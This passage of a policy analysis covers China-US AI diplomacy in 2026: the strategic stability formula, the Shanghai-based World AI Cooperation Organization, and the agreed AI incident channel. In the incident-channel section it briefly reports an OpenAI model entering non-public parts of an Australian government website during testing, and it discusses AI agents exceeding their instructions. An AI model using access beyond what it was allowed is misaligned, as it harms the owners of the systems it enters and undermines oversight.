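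The word "competition" had also become easier for Beijing to accept. Under Biden, accepting it would have meant endorsing American officials' description of their own policy. By 2026, according to Wu, "competition" was no longer a buzzword in the Trump administration's China policy, and Trump had said in his banquet toast that the two countries were partners rather than competitors. Xi could give competition a subordinate place in his own formula without appearing to give in.

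The other reading is that Beijing has replaced the American frame with its own. Liu argues that in Chinese usage, strategic stability means that the United States should respect China's core interests, stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition, and handle disputes within limits acceptable to Beijing. Clarke, too, expects Beijing to regard Trump's acceptance of the phrase as a victory, even if he did not accept its content. *米中首脳会談と「建設的戦略安定関係」* (Yamaguchi 2026), an analysis from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, finds that China went into the summit seeking a political basis for stable relations and stressed diplomacy between the leaders and its core interests.

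Wu expects the formula to "dilute the narrative of competition". Diao goes further, presenting strategic competition and strategic stability as alternatives and claiming that both governments have now chosen stability. This claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing has accepted competition under another name. But Wu also told the Chinese press that a stable relationship would win "time and space for our development", and gaining time to grow stronger is a competitor's reason for wanting stability.

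Liu and Clarke each provide evidence for both readings. The two are not entirely opposed, because Beijing can want limits on competition and also want to define them. Campbell and Sullivan wanted the same for the United States in 2019. The remaining dispute is whether Beijing will accept limits on its own conduct that it did not choose alone.

Agreeing to a limit that disadvantages China would be evidence that Beijing accepts competition within limits. For example, Beijing might keep a military or AI channel open after an American arms sale to Taiwan, or agree not to restrict rare earths during a dispute over chips. It would also be evidence if Chinese officials named something that China itself does as improper competition. The Chinese explanations from May contain no example of either.

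The replacement reading would gain support if Beijing cited the formula against American policies but never applied it to its own. Shen did this within days of the summit. He said the United States could not talk about stability while sending the wrong signals on Taiwan, overextending national security in technology and applying unilateral pressure on trade, but he gave no comparable list for China. The Zhong Sheng commentary likewise told the American side to handle Taiwan with the utmost caution. Neither was a government statement, but Xi had said the same about Taiwan in the talks.

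The evidence from May alone better supports the replacement reading, because Beijing wrote the definition and all the specific demands were on Washington. The AI incident channel that Beijing agreed to in September is some evidence for acceptance, since it would put duties on both governments.

### Applying the formula to AI

Chinese officials and state media soon had to say how the formula applied to AI, where the two countries compete most openly. On 1 June *People's Daily* published a commentary calling AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. Tian considered it one of Beijing's clearest statements so far on AI's place in the relationship (*World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). As its title indicates, *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, stressed the conditions attached to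 the offer.

Four days later, CCTV asked Mao Ning about Western reports that the global AI race had become a contest between China and the United States and might divide the world into rival technology blocs. The reporter added that companies in the two countries were also working together. State media had now asked all three of the main questions put to the ministry about the summit and AI, so the ministry probably wanted to answer them.

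Mao replied that AI should not belong to the major countries, much less be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). State media again translated a key remark differently. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes her as warning against letting AI slide into "an arena of confrontation". Zhao's *China Daily* article, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (2026), quotes her as warning against a slide into "competition and confrontation".

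The translations have different implications for the May formula. In Xinhua's translation, Mao opposes only confrontation, which is consistent with competition within limits. In *China Daily*'s, she seems to oppose competition over AI altogether, although China was plainly competing and Xi had just said that competition could be healthy. The ministry's version falls between the two, because its phrase "dominated by" resembles the old complaint about defining the relationship by competition but allows that some competition exists. This version is probably the safest guide, since it is the official English text and best fits what Chinese officials had said before.

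Mao cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, the annual Shanghai conference and China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. All three are aimed at the whole world, particularly countries that do not want two major powers to own the technology. She did not mention constructive strategic stability or the AI dialogue that the presidents had agreed to start. She thus rejected "AI race" as a description but did not indicate what competition within proper limits would mean for chips or models.

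Chinese scholars discussed AI competition more directly. A *China Daily* article by scholars at Fudan University called acknowledging competition "the necessary starting point" for serious cooperation on governance. It argued that AI needs guardrails because its wide reach "magnifies the costs of competition". An American supporter of managed competition could agree with both points. But the article also said that China would not passively accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone, so it favored guardrails written by both countries.

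By late June, official media were using the May agreement to criticize American conduct. *AI for good* (People's Daily, 2026) complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation" despite what the presidents had agreed. At the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Xi repeated China's objection to "overstretching" national security concerns (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

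## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

On 16 July 2026, two months after the Beijing summit, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No G7 country signed. Beijing had produced principles, resolutions and proposals on AI since 2023, but WAICO was its first attempt to found an institution that other governments would join by treaty. Official summaries of the agreement mostly cover training, technology and industrial cooperation, and contain almost nothing about limits on what governments or laboratories may do with AI.

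### From proposal to signing

Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, at the Shanghai conference that produced the Action Plan. Xi then promoted it himself at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. He attended the session on 1 November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). After Xi had backed it in front of other leaders, Chinese officials could hardly drop it.

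At a press conference on 17 June 2026, the Chinese government's information office presented a white paper on global governance, said that preparations for WAICO were speeding up and invited all parties to join. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, was still calling Shanghai the tentative headquarters four weeks before the signing. According to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, work on WAICO accelerated after China and Zambia promoted AI training and technical help at the UN headquarters in New York.

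Before the ceremony, no government had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which draws on Reuters. A week earlier, American and Chinese officials had argued at a UN meeting on AI. The Americans said heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and the Chinese presented their cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

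Wang Yi signed for China, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended. A good number of developing countries also signed, explicitly endorsing one of Beijing's proposed institutions. Basu had not found them doing so in May.

### What the agreement contains

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. Its members are therefore states, and it is not part of the United Nations, though the ministry says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

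On 19 July, Xinhua, citing unnamed sources, listed three priorities for the organization. The first is to help developing countries build AI capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects. The third is to support the United Nations and carry out the Global Digital Compact.

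RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists somewhat different functions. It includes open source but puts harmonizing technical standards first and making different countries' systems work together second. Xinhua's three priorities do not mention standards. This may only be a difference in emphasis, but harmonizing standards would give WAICO much more commercial influence than running training courses.

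The official summaries omit the agreement's most important provisions. Xinhua lists WAICO's organs, decision-making procedures and membership among the subjects covered, without describing them, and Beijing does not appear to have published the full text. It is therefore unclear who will run the organization, who will pay for it, how a member can leave, and how many governments must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

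The voting rule would show how much control Beijing has kept. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the other members can easily outvote China. If WAICO decides by consensus, China can block any decision, but so can any other member, including Laos. If votes depend on contributions and China pays half the budget, the others cannot pass anything without China's support.

The date of WAICO's founding is somewhat uncertain. Xi announced on 17 July that it had come into being, and the headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also describes it as already created. But two days later Xinhua reported in Chinese that the agreement had laid the basis for WAICO's "formal establishment" and later operation. In November the Foreign Ministry was still talking about preparations to set it up. So far, WAICO probably consists of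 a signed agreement and a preparatory effort, without a working staff.

Signing a treaty of this kind normally shows that a government intends to join, but the government is bound only when it ratifies or accepts the treaty. China ratified the agreement on 6 November, when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved it in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published. At the same meeting, lawmakers passed a law against cross-border corruption and another on the Antarctic, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). Three days later, Guo Jiakun said that China was the first member to ratify, as Xinhua reported in Chinese.

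Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. The instruction suggests that China keeps the treaty's records and will count the ratifications. China and Russia are the only members known to have accepted the treaty.

### The members and the absentees

The Chinese ministry named only five of the 28 foreign governments that signed on 16 July. TNW, Caixin Global and RCC identify ten others. TNW also reports that the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, which brings the total to 29 if the twelve do not include China.

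| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia and eight others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

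Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which reproduces an official notice, reports the eight later signatures. They bring the total to 37. In November, Guo counted 38 founding members, including the later signatories, so one more government must have signed on another date.

No G7 country has signed, and no European Union country was among the first 29 signatories. The Chinese announcements list only governments that signed, so an absent country may have refused, still be deciding, or never have been seriously approached.

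The 38 countries that have joined WAICO are about a fifth of the UN's membership, a small share for a world organization. More than 140 governments sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building, a similar subject, so at least a hundred of those sponsors have not joined. Joining is harder than sponsoring a resolution, which is free, because a new organization may require fees and staff, and a government that wants good relations with Washington may prefer to wait. WAICO was also less than five months old at the start of December.

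### Xi's speech and the cooperation plan

Xi opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July. Xinhua reported that he called WAICO a major Chinese move to answer "the call of the Global South". He also called it an "important milestone in the history of AI development".

Caixin Global's summary lists the pledges that came with it. China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. It will set up centers for applying AI with regional groups in Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa and Latin America, and with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS, two groups in which China is a leading member. It will also bring Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, to 30 countries.

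The training pledge is useful but small. If China shared the places evenly among 125 developing countries, each would get eight a year. Eight engineers could make a real difference to a weather service or ministry in a small country, but they could not do much to narrow the AI gap between Ethiopia and China.

Xi made these pledges on China's behalf, and they do not seem to depend on WAICO membership. The training is for developing countries in general, and one of the partner groups is the African Union, most of whose 55 members have not signed. This makes it less likely that Beijing is using the pledges to buy signatures. It also means that WAICO has no publicly announced money of its own.

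On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's state planning agency) and other government departments issued an international cooperation plan. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open source, applications and training. It encourages countries to build open-source communities together and to cooperate on "AI Plus", China's program for bringing AI into ordinary industries. The commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with other countries.

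No agency was publicly responsible for carrying out the Action Plan of 2025. Under the cooperation plan, foreign ministries at least know which office to ask about progress on China's promises, but *China Daily* reports no budget, quantities or deadlines.

Of the areas it does report, computing power would require the most sacrifice from China, because a Chinese laboratory can't use an advanced chip while an Ethiopian university is using it. The amount of computing power China lends to other countries will therefore be better evidence of its generosity than the number of open models they use.

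### Access instead of limits

American guardrails proposals address what two governments that could harm each other should refrain from doing or should tell each other. WAICO focuses instead on how countries that have little AI of their own can get more.

China also has a different role in WAICO, where it is a supplier and the danger is that poorer countries will go without AI, than in a negotiation over guardrails, where it is one of two possible sources of danger and has to accept restrictions. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that are being left behind in the AI race. The same approach helps Beijing argue against American chip controls. Washington defends the controls as limits on China's military, but a government that cannot afford computing power may see them mainly as a reason chips are scarce.

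China also stands to gain commercially. Xinhua put the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, and counted over 6,200 AI companies. If WAICO matches countries that need AI with countries that can provide it, many of the providers will be Chinese companies.

Still, the concern about access is fair. At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking rather than make them easier. Neither country would gain much from a hotline between Beijing and Washington. Americans discussing guardrails tend to treat such countries as bystanders, although these countries would also suffer if the two powers mishandled AI.

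Wider access to AI does not reduce the risks that guardrails are meant to address. WAICO's training courses could not help Beijing find out whether an intrusion by an American AI agent was an accident. Wider access could also make some risks worse. WAICO would encourage open-source AI, while Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. These aims are compatible for weak models but conflict for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Beijing's published account of WAICO does not address this conflict.

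Beijing pursued both approaches at once. It was preparing for AI talks with Washington when it founded WAICO, and in September it agreed to set up the incident channel. If talks with the Americans stall, WAICO lets Chinese officials say that they are governing AI with 37 other countries and ask why the United States is not taking part.

### Whether WAICO has a safety function

WAICO's aims include safety, but the available public accounts describe no safety work. The ministry's summary includes the word "safe", and RCC lists the promotion of "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions" as an objective. None of the three priorities Xinhua lists is about safety. The official accounts do not mention testing models, reporting incidents, inspecting laboratories or keeping AI out of weapons.

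Xinhua also reported that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That will reassure cautious governments, and it still allows for necessary constraints. But Beijing has not given an example of a necessary constraint, and an organization that recruits members by promising not to restrict them will find it hard to restrict them later.

In the Belarusian state press, SB News' *Development under control* goes further, describing WAICO as a step toward controlling AI "for human safety". WAICO's published functions do not support this. Xi did promise in his speech that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, but those are measures China would take at home. The Mazu system may well save lives by using AI to protect people from storms, but a safety body of the kind the guardrails proposals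 describe would protect people from harm caused by AI.

Guterres came closer to describing such a body than Beijing did. According to Caixin Global, he called for mutually recognized governance standards on model testing, risk identification and liability for harm. WAICO could take this up as part of the standards-harmonizing role that RCC describes. The Action Plan had already suggested that countries recognize each other's safety assessments.

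It would be sensible for the organization to start with ordinary product safety. Suppose several members want to use the same Chinese model for medical advice. Developers test most thoroughly in the languages they know best, and a model that refuses to recommend a dangerous dose in Chinese may recommend it in Lao or Amharic. Laos and Ethiopia could write test questions with their own doctors, run them on the model and share the results with other members. This would take some money and a few good engineers, but it wouldn't require an agreement between the great powers.

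The most dangerous models are a harder problem, because China is the only known member with laboratories near the frontier. Chinese officials have not proposed a WAICO rule requiring outside tests before very capable models are released, and in practice such a rule would apply mostly to Chinese companies. It could be valuable even without American participation, since other countries would learn more about some of the world's most widely used open models, and Beijing would have accepted a limit mainly on itself.

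### The argument over a bloc outside the United Nations

The main criticism of WAICO is that China is gathering friendly governments into a bloc and bypassing the United Nations, which Beijing says should be the main channel for governing AI. Caixin Global describes WAICO as "operating outside the UN system" and as evidence of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Analysts cited by TNW see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process and the European Union's AI Act.

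The timing lends some support to the criticism. A month after Li made his proposal, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out how the scientific panel and global dialogue agreed on in 2024 would work. Every UN member, including the United States, can take part in the dialogue. China supported both bodies and then founded a third in which, so far, it does not have to deal with American objections.

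Some of the founders fit the description of a bloc. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran have all been under American sanctions for years and have an obvious interest in technology that Washington cannot cut off. Russia's official newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, was also readier than Beijing to talk about rivalry. Its article *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) said WAICO should prevent a digital inequality that could get worse in a "race" to develop AI.

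Beijing replies that WAICO is open to everyone and supports the United Nations. Guo said in November that China hoped more countries would join, and Xinhua reported that members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. This openness distinguishes WAICO from the G7, which a country cannot join by signing an agreement, and, at least on paper, from the "exclusive groups" that Beijing attacked in 2023.

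A commentary in *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, adds that AI governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented and gives developing countries far too little representation. The complaint about representation is stronger, since the G7 was drafting rules for AI with no developing country among its members. Fragmentation is a strange reason to found another organization, since that could add to the problem. A better defense would be that WAICO could run projects, while the UN bodies produce reports and discussions. Its usefulness would then depend on those projects, and it has not yet announced any of its own.

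Guterres gave Beijing valuable support by attending the ceremony and the conference. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He also praised China's open models, according to Caixin Global. He evidently did not see the new organization as an affront to the United Nations.

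He did not give WAICO priority either. He also said that every nation needed a seat at the table, which every nation has in the UN dialogue but not yet in WAICO. Caixin Global reports that he used the same speech to promote the UN's own work, including a network for building AI capacity that more than 20 countries had joined and a planned global fund for AI development. These overlap with WAICO's first priority and could either complement its work or compete with it for the same donors and officials.

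The way several members have acted also suggests that they do not see WAICO as a bloc. Kazakhstan joined another international AI partnership in June (Raimbekova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation*), about three weeks before it signed the Shanghai agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then praised China's leadership and asked to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. He told the conference that AI governance offered a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. Kazakhstan seems to be collecting partners, much as Basu expected developing countries to do. Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam trade too much with the United States to want to choose sides.

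WAICO could still divide the market for AI without requiring loyalty from anyone. If its members adopt common technical standards based on how Chinese chips and models work, a ministry in Tashkent that buys an American system will have to pay extra to connect it to systems that follow those standards. The agreement reportedly promises that the ministry would be free to buy the American system, but most ministries would buy the cheaper one.

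## The AI dialogue, the incident channel and human control, September to November 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Beijing agreed to the first AI guardrail that would require Chinese officials to act. China and the United States decided to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and to hold a regular AI Dialogue. Their 2024 Lima statement had only affirmed a principle about nuclear weapons, and their Geneva talks that year had led to no second round. By early December 2026, the two governments were not known to have opened the channel or held the next round of the new dialogue.

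### The New York talks

Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments should talk about AI. Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Each side suggested that the other needed the talks more. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Bessent had said in May that Washington could hold such talks because it was in the lead.

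Both governments also had complaints about the other's companies. According to *US and China set for September AI talks amid security tensions*, Bessent wanted to examine evidence that Chinese developers had built American models into their systems without permission. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to know how Washington would oversee the release of the most advanced American models, and whether it planned to restrict Chinese open models. Chinese officials were particularly worried about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is known for finding flaws in software. This is a reasonable safety concern because some of that software is Chinese.

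He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, despite its headline. It reports in a seven-word final sentence that the two teams discussed AI.

Bessent gave more detail. He said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The idea for the channel therefore seems to have come from Washington, and Beijing accepted it within a week. That was quick for a government that had explained for years why it distrusted American hotlines, although the two sides may have discussed the idea privately over the summer.

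### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

Four days later He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, described the New York meeting as the two sides' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times reported. He Lifeng and Bessent lead the mechanism, a series of trade negotiations, and New York was its eighth round. The negotiators also discussed tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards, and the trade truce. They extended the truce by two months on 23 September, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026).

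This setting makes it easier to tie AI to other issues. Trade negotiators are used to trading concessions on one subject for concessions on another, and the same few people were handling tariffs, farm purchases and AI. Beijing might offer to discuss model testing in return for lower tariffs, or postpone a meeting on AI because of a quarrel over chips. This would be ordinary diplomacy for most subjects, but a warning about a runaway AI agent is useful only if it arrives quickly, and neither government should be able to hold it back to win a trade concession.

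The setting also affects which officials take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the Chinese bodies with a stake in AI risk, including the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning agency, the foreign ministry, the police, the intelligence service and the army. The Commerce Ministry is not on the list. Several of these bodies sent officials to Geneva in 2024, but Xinhua named only He Lifeng on the Chinese side in New York.

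In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had recommended almost the opposite arrangement in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiations, and delegations that paired senior officials with technical experts. They also wanted to keep export controls out of the talks, which is hard when the officials attending are responsible for trade.

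There is still a good case for using the trade talks. He Lifeng is a vice premier and Politburo member, so he can get an answer from any of the ministries on Asia Society's list. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side in Geneva, ran one department of the Foreign Ministry. The trade negotiators had also met eight times, whereas the Geneva group met once. Both governments want the trade truce, so neither is likely to walk out over a minor insult.

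The AI Dialogue may not have stayed inside the trade talks. Two days after He Yadong spoke, Beijing published a list of eight summit outcomes, with trade fifth and AI seventh, and did not connect the two. He Yadong had promised close communication on "follow-up work" through the trade mechanism, but he could have meant the work on tariffs. Bessent was still the main American spokesman on the dialogue in November, which suggests that the Treasury was still in charge of it. Beijing has not announced which Chinese ministry is in charge.

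### Whether Beijing wanted AI left "exactly where it is"

Trump spent the week of the summit arguing against limits on AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The next day Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Amodei proposed that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system.

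On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post and a Bloomberg report that he expected no moves toward guardrails at the summit. According to Roytburg, Trump also wrote that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice.

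Hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". In their meeting, according to a Chinese state media account quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Xi proposed that they continue the AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) was among the reports that presented the two men as opposed.

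Trump's claim has some basis. Earlier that month, Amodei and others called for tighter control of the most advanced models. In response, Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. Neither government wanted to slow its own companies. At the White House, Xi did not ask for a binding limit either, and a government could promise to keep AI under human control without changing its laws.

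The claim is wrong, though, as a description of Beijing's whole position. Xi asked for continued talks and joint action against misuse. He also wanted looser American chip controls, which Roytburg counted among Xi's main requests that week, so he did not want everything left as it was. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed Trump's version. A fairer summary is that Beijing, like Trump, was in no hurry to accept new restrictions on its own laboratories.

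Roytburg also notes that Xi's line about human control closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and describes it as borrowed from the UN. Xi was more likely repeating himself, since his 2023 initiative had used almost the same words.

At the summit, Trump agreed to a guardrail, the incident channel, even though he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may not consider a hotline a guardrail, since it doesn't restrict what American companies can build.

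### The two texts

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua published Beijing's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on Saturday. As this comparison shows, the passages on AI are so similar that officials must have agreed on most of the wording. The American quotations come from the copy of the fact sheet in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

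| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |

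The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only "AI", as did every Chinese official who later spoke about the dialogue. Either Xi agreed out of politeness and his officials ignored the agreement, or he never agreed.

The difference over the date is small but could matter. The American text sets a deadline and the Chinese text sets a month, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American one. Read very strictly, "by November" could mean before the month began, but in ordinary use a meeting on 30 November would have satisfied both texts. The Chinese wording is easier to check, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) repeats it, referring to the "next round" in November. Both governments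 evidently counted New York as the first exchange.

Neither text contains a promise to test models, limit their release or keep them out of weapons. Beijing treated military matters separately, adding below its eight numbered outcomes that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An accident involving a military AI system might therefore fall under the AI channel, the military one or both, and a duty officer would need to know which before the accident happened.

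### What the incident channel would have to do

The official descriptions of the channel differ in scope. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents related to national security, while the September texts cover "AI incidents" of any kind. EconoTimes reported that by November he was describing the channel as a way for each government to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

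In June an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would first have had to notice the intrusion and report it to the American government. An American official would then have had to decide that it was serious and send a notice to a Chinese office, which would have had to alert the ministry. The channel covers only the step between the two governments, and a delay at any other step could make the warning useless.

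According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries shared no criteria for when an incident deserved a notice and no understanding of how to respond.

Setting the threshold for reporting is difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI agents run by American companies exceed their instructions 1,000 times a year, that 20 of these cases reach Chinese computers and that one does serious damage. If Washington reported every case, the Chinese office would get about three notices a day and would soon stop reading them carefully. If it reported only serious damage, it would send one notice a year, after the damage was done. Reporting all 20 intrusions would be manageable, but Washington would be admitting to some that Beijing had never noticed.

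Open models complicate this further, because a Chinese company that publishes one can't see how others use it. If criminals in a third country used the model to attack an American bank, Beijing might know less about the attack than the bank did, and could deny that a Chinese model was involved at all. The channel will be much more useful to Washington if it also lets the victim's government ask the other government what it knows.

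Neither country has an obvious office to run it. Asia Society found that Beijing lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Washington had started to build a classified evaluation process under a June 2026 executive order, but it was voluntary, incomplete and focused on cybersecurity. Several agencies were also competing to lead it. Asia Society expected any wider arrangement to take at least one or two years.

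Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, though he warned that distrust could slow even this. A weekly test message would also be a sensible start, because it would reveal nothing and would at least show whether someone answers.

### Guo Jiakun, Wang Yi and Bessent on the dialogue

On 28 September Guo Jiakun gave the first Chinese explanation of how the dialogue fitted into the wider relationship. He called exchanges with Washington on AI "integral to the vision" of constructive strategic stability, the formula Xi had announced in May, as Xinhua reported. This gave the dialogue more importance than the brief mention of AI in New York had. It also gave Beijing a reason to suspend the talks if it decided Washington had broken the formula's terms, though Guo did not threaten to do so.

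The formula had changed slightly. In May the White House had added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", words missing from Xi's four-part definition. In Washington the two presidents agreed on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Beijing had thus accepted the American addition and put its own word in front. In Chinese diplomacy, "respect" usually covers Taiwan and the party's rule at home. The title of the White House fact sheet keeps only "fair" and "reciprocal".

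On 23 October, Wang went further than the September text. He said that the two countries should guard against AI risks but also "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This was more ambitious than the dialogue the presidents had set up, which was only for exchanging views, and Wang's seat on the Politburo gave it weight. But he was speaking to John Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's board, and Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist. Both were private Americans, so he could suggest joint rules without having to present a draft.

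His proposal is also in tension with Guo's statement, less than four weeks earlier, that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. If China and the United States wrote rules for the whole world, most countries would not see them until they were finished. Beijing could answer that the two countries would only discuss rules before taking them to the UN, as each did with its own resolution in 2024, but Wang did not explain how his proposal would work.

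Bessent described the American agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before releasing them and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He said both countries would go on competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. This amounted to managed competition, though not under that name, and it came from an administration that had shown little interest in guardrails a year earlier.

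Beijing had not publicly agreed to this agenda. Its September summary mentions risks and benefits but not testing, and its officials had talked about human control as a goal without saying how to achieve it. A discussion of how to test models before release would probably be the most useful part of the dialogue, even if each government kept its results secret.

### Shenzhen and the dispute over military AI

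Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. In public, the leaders again sounded very different on AI. Trump argued that rules might hold back innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

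The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement, though it does report that the two men agreed to draw up an "action plan" for building constructive strategic stability. It does not mention military AI or any reply from Trump on AI.

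Bessent was much more specific on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Later in the interview he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

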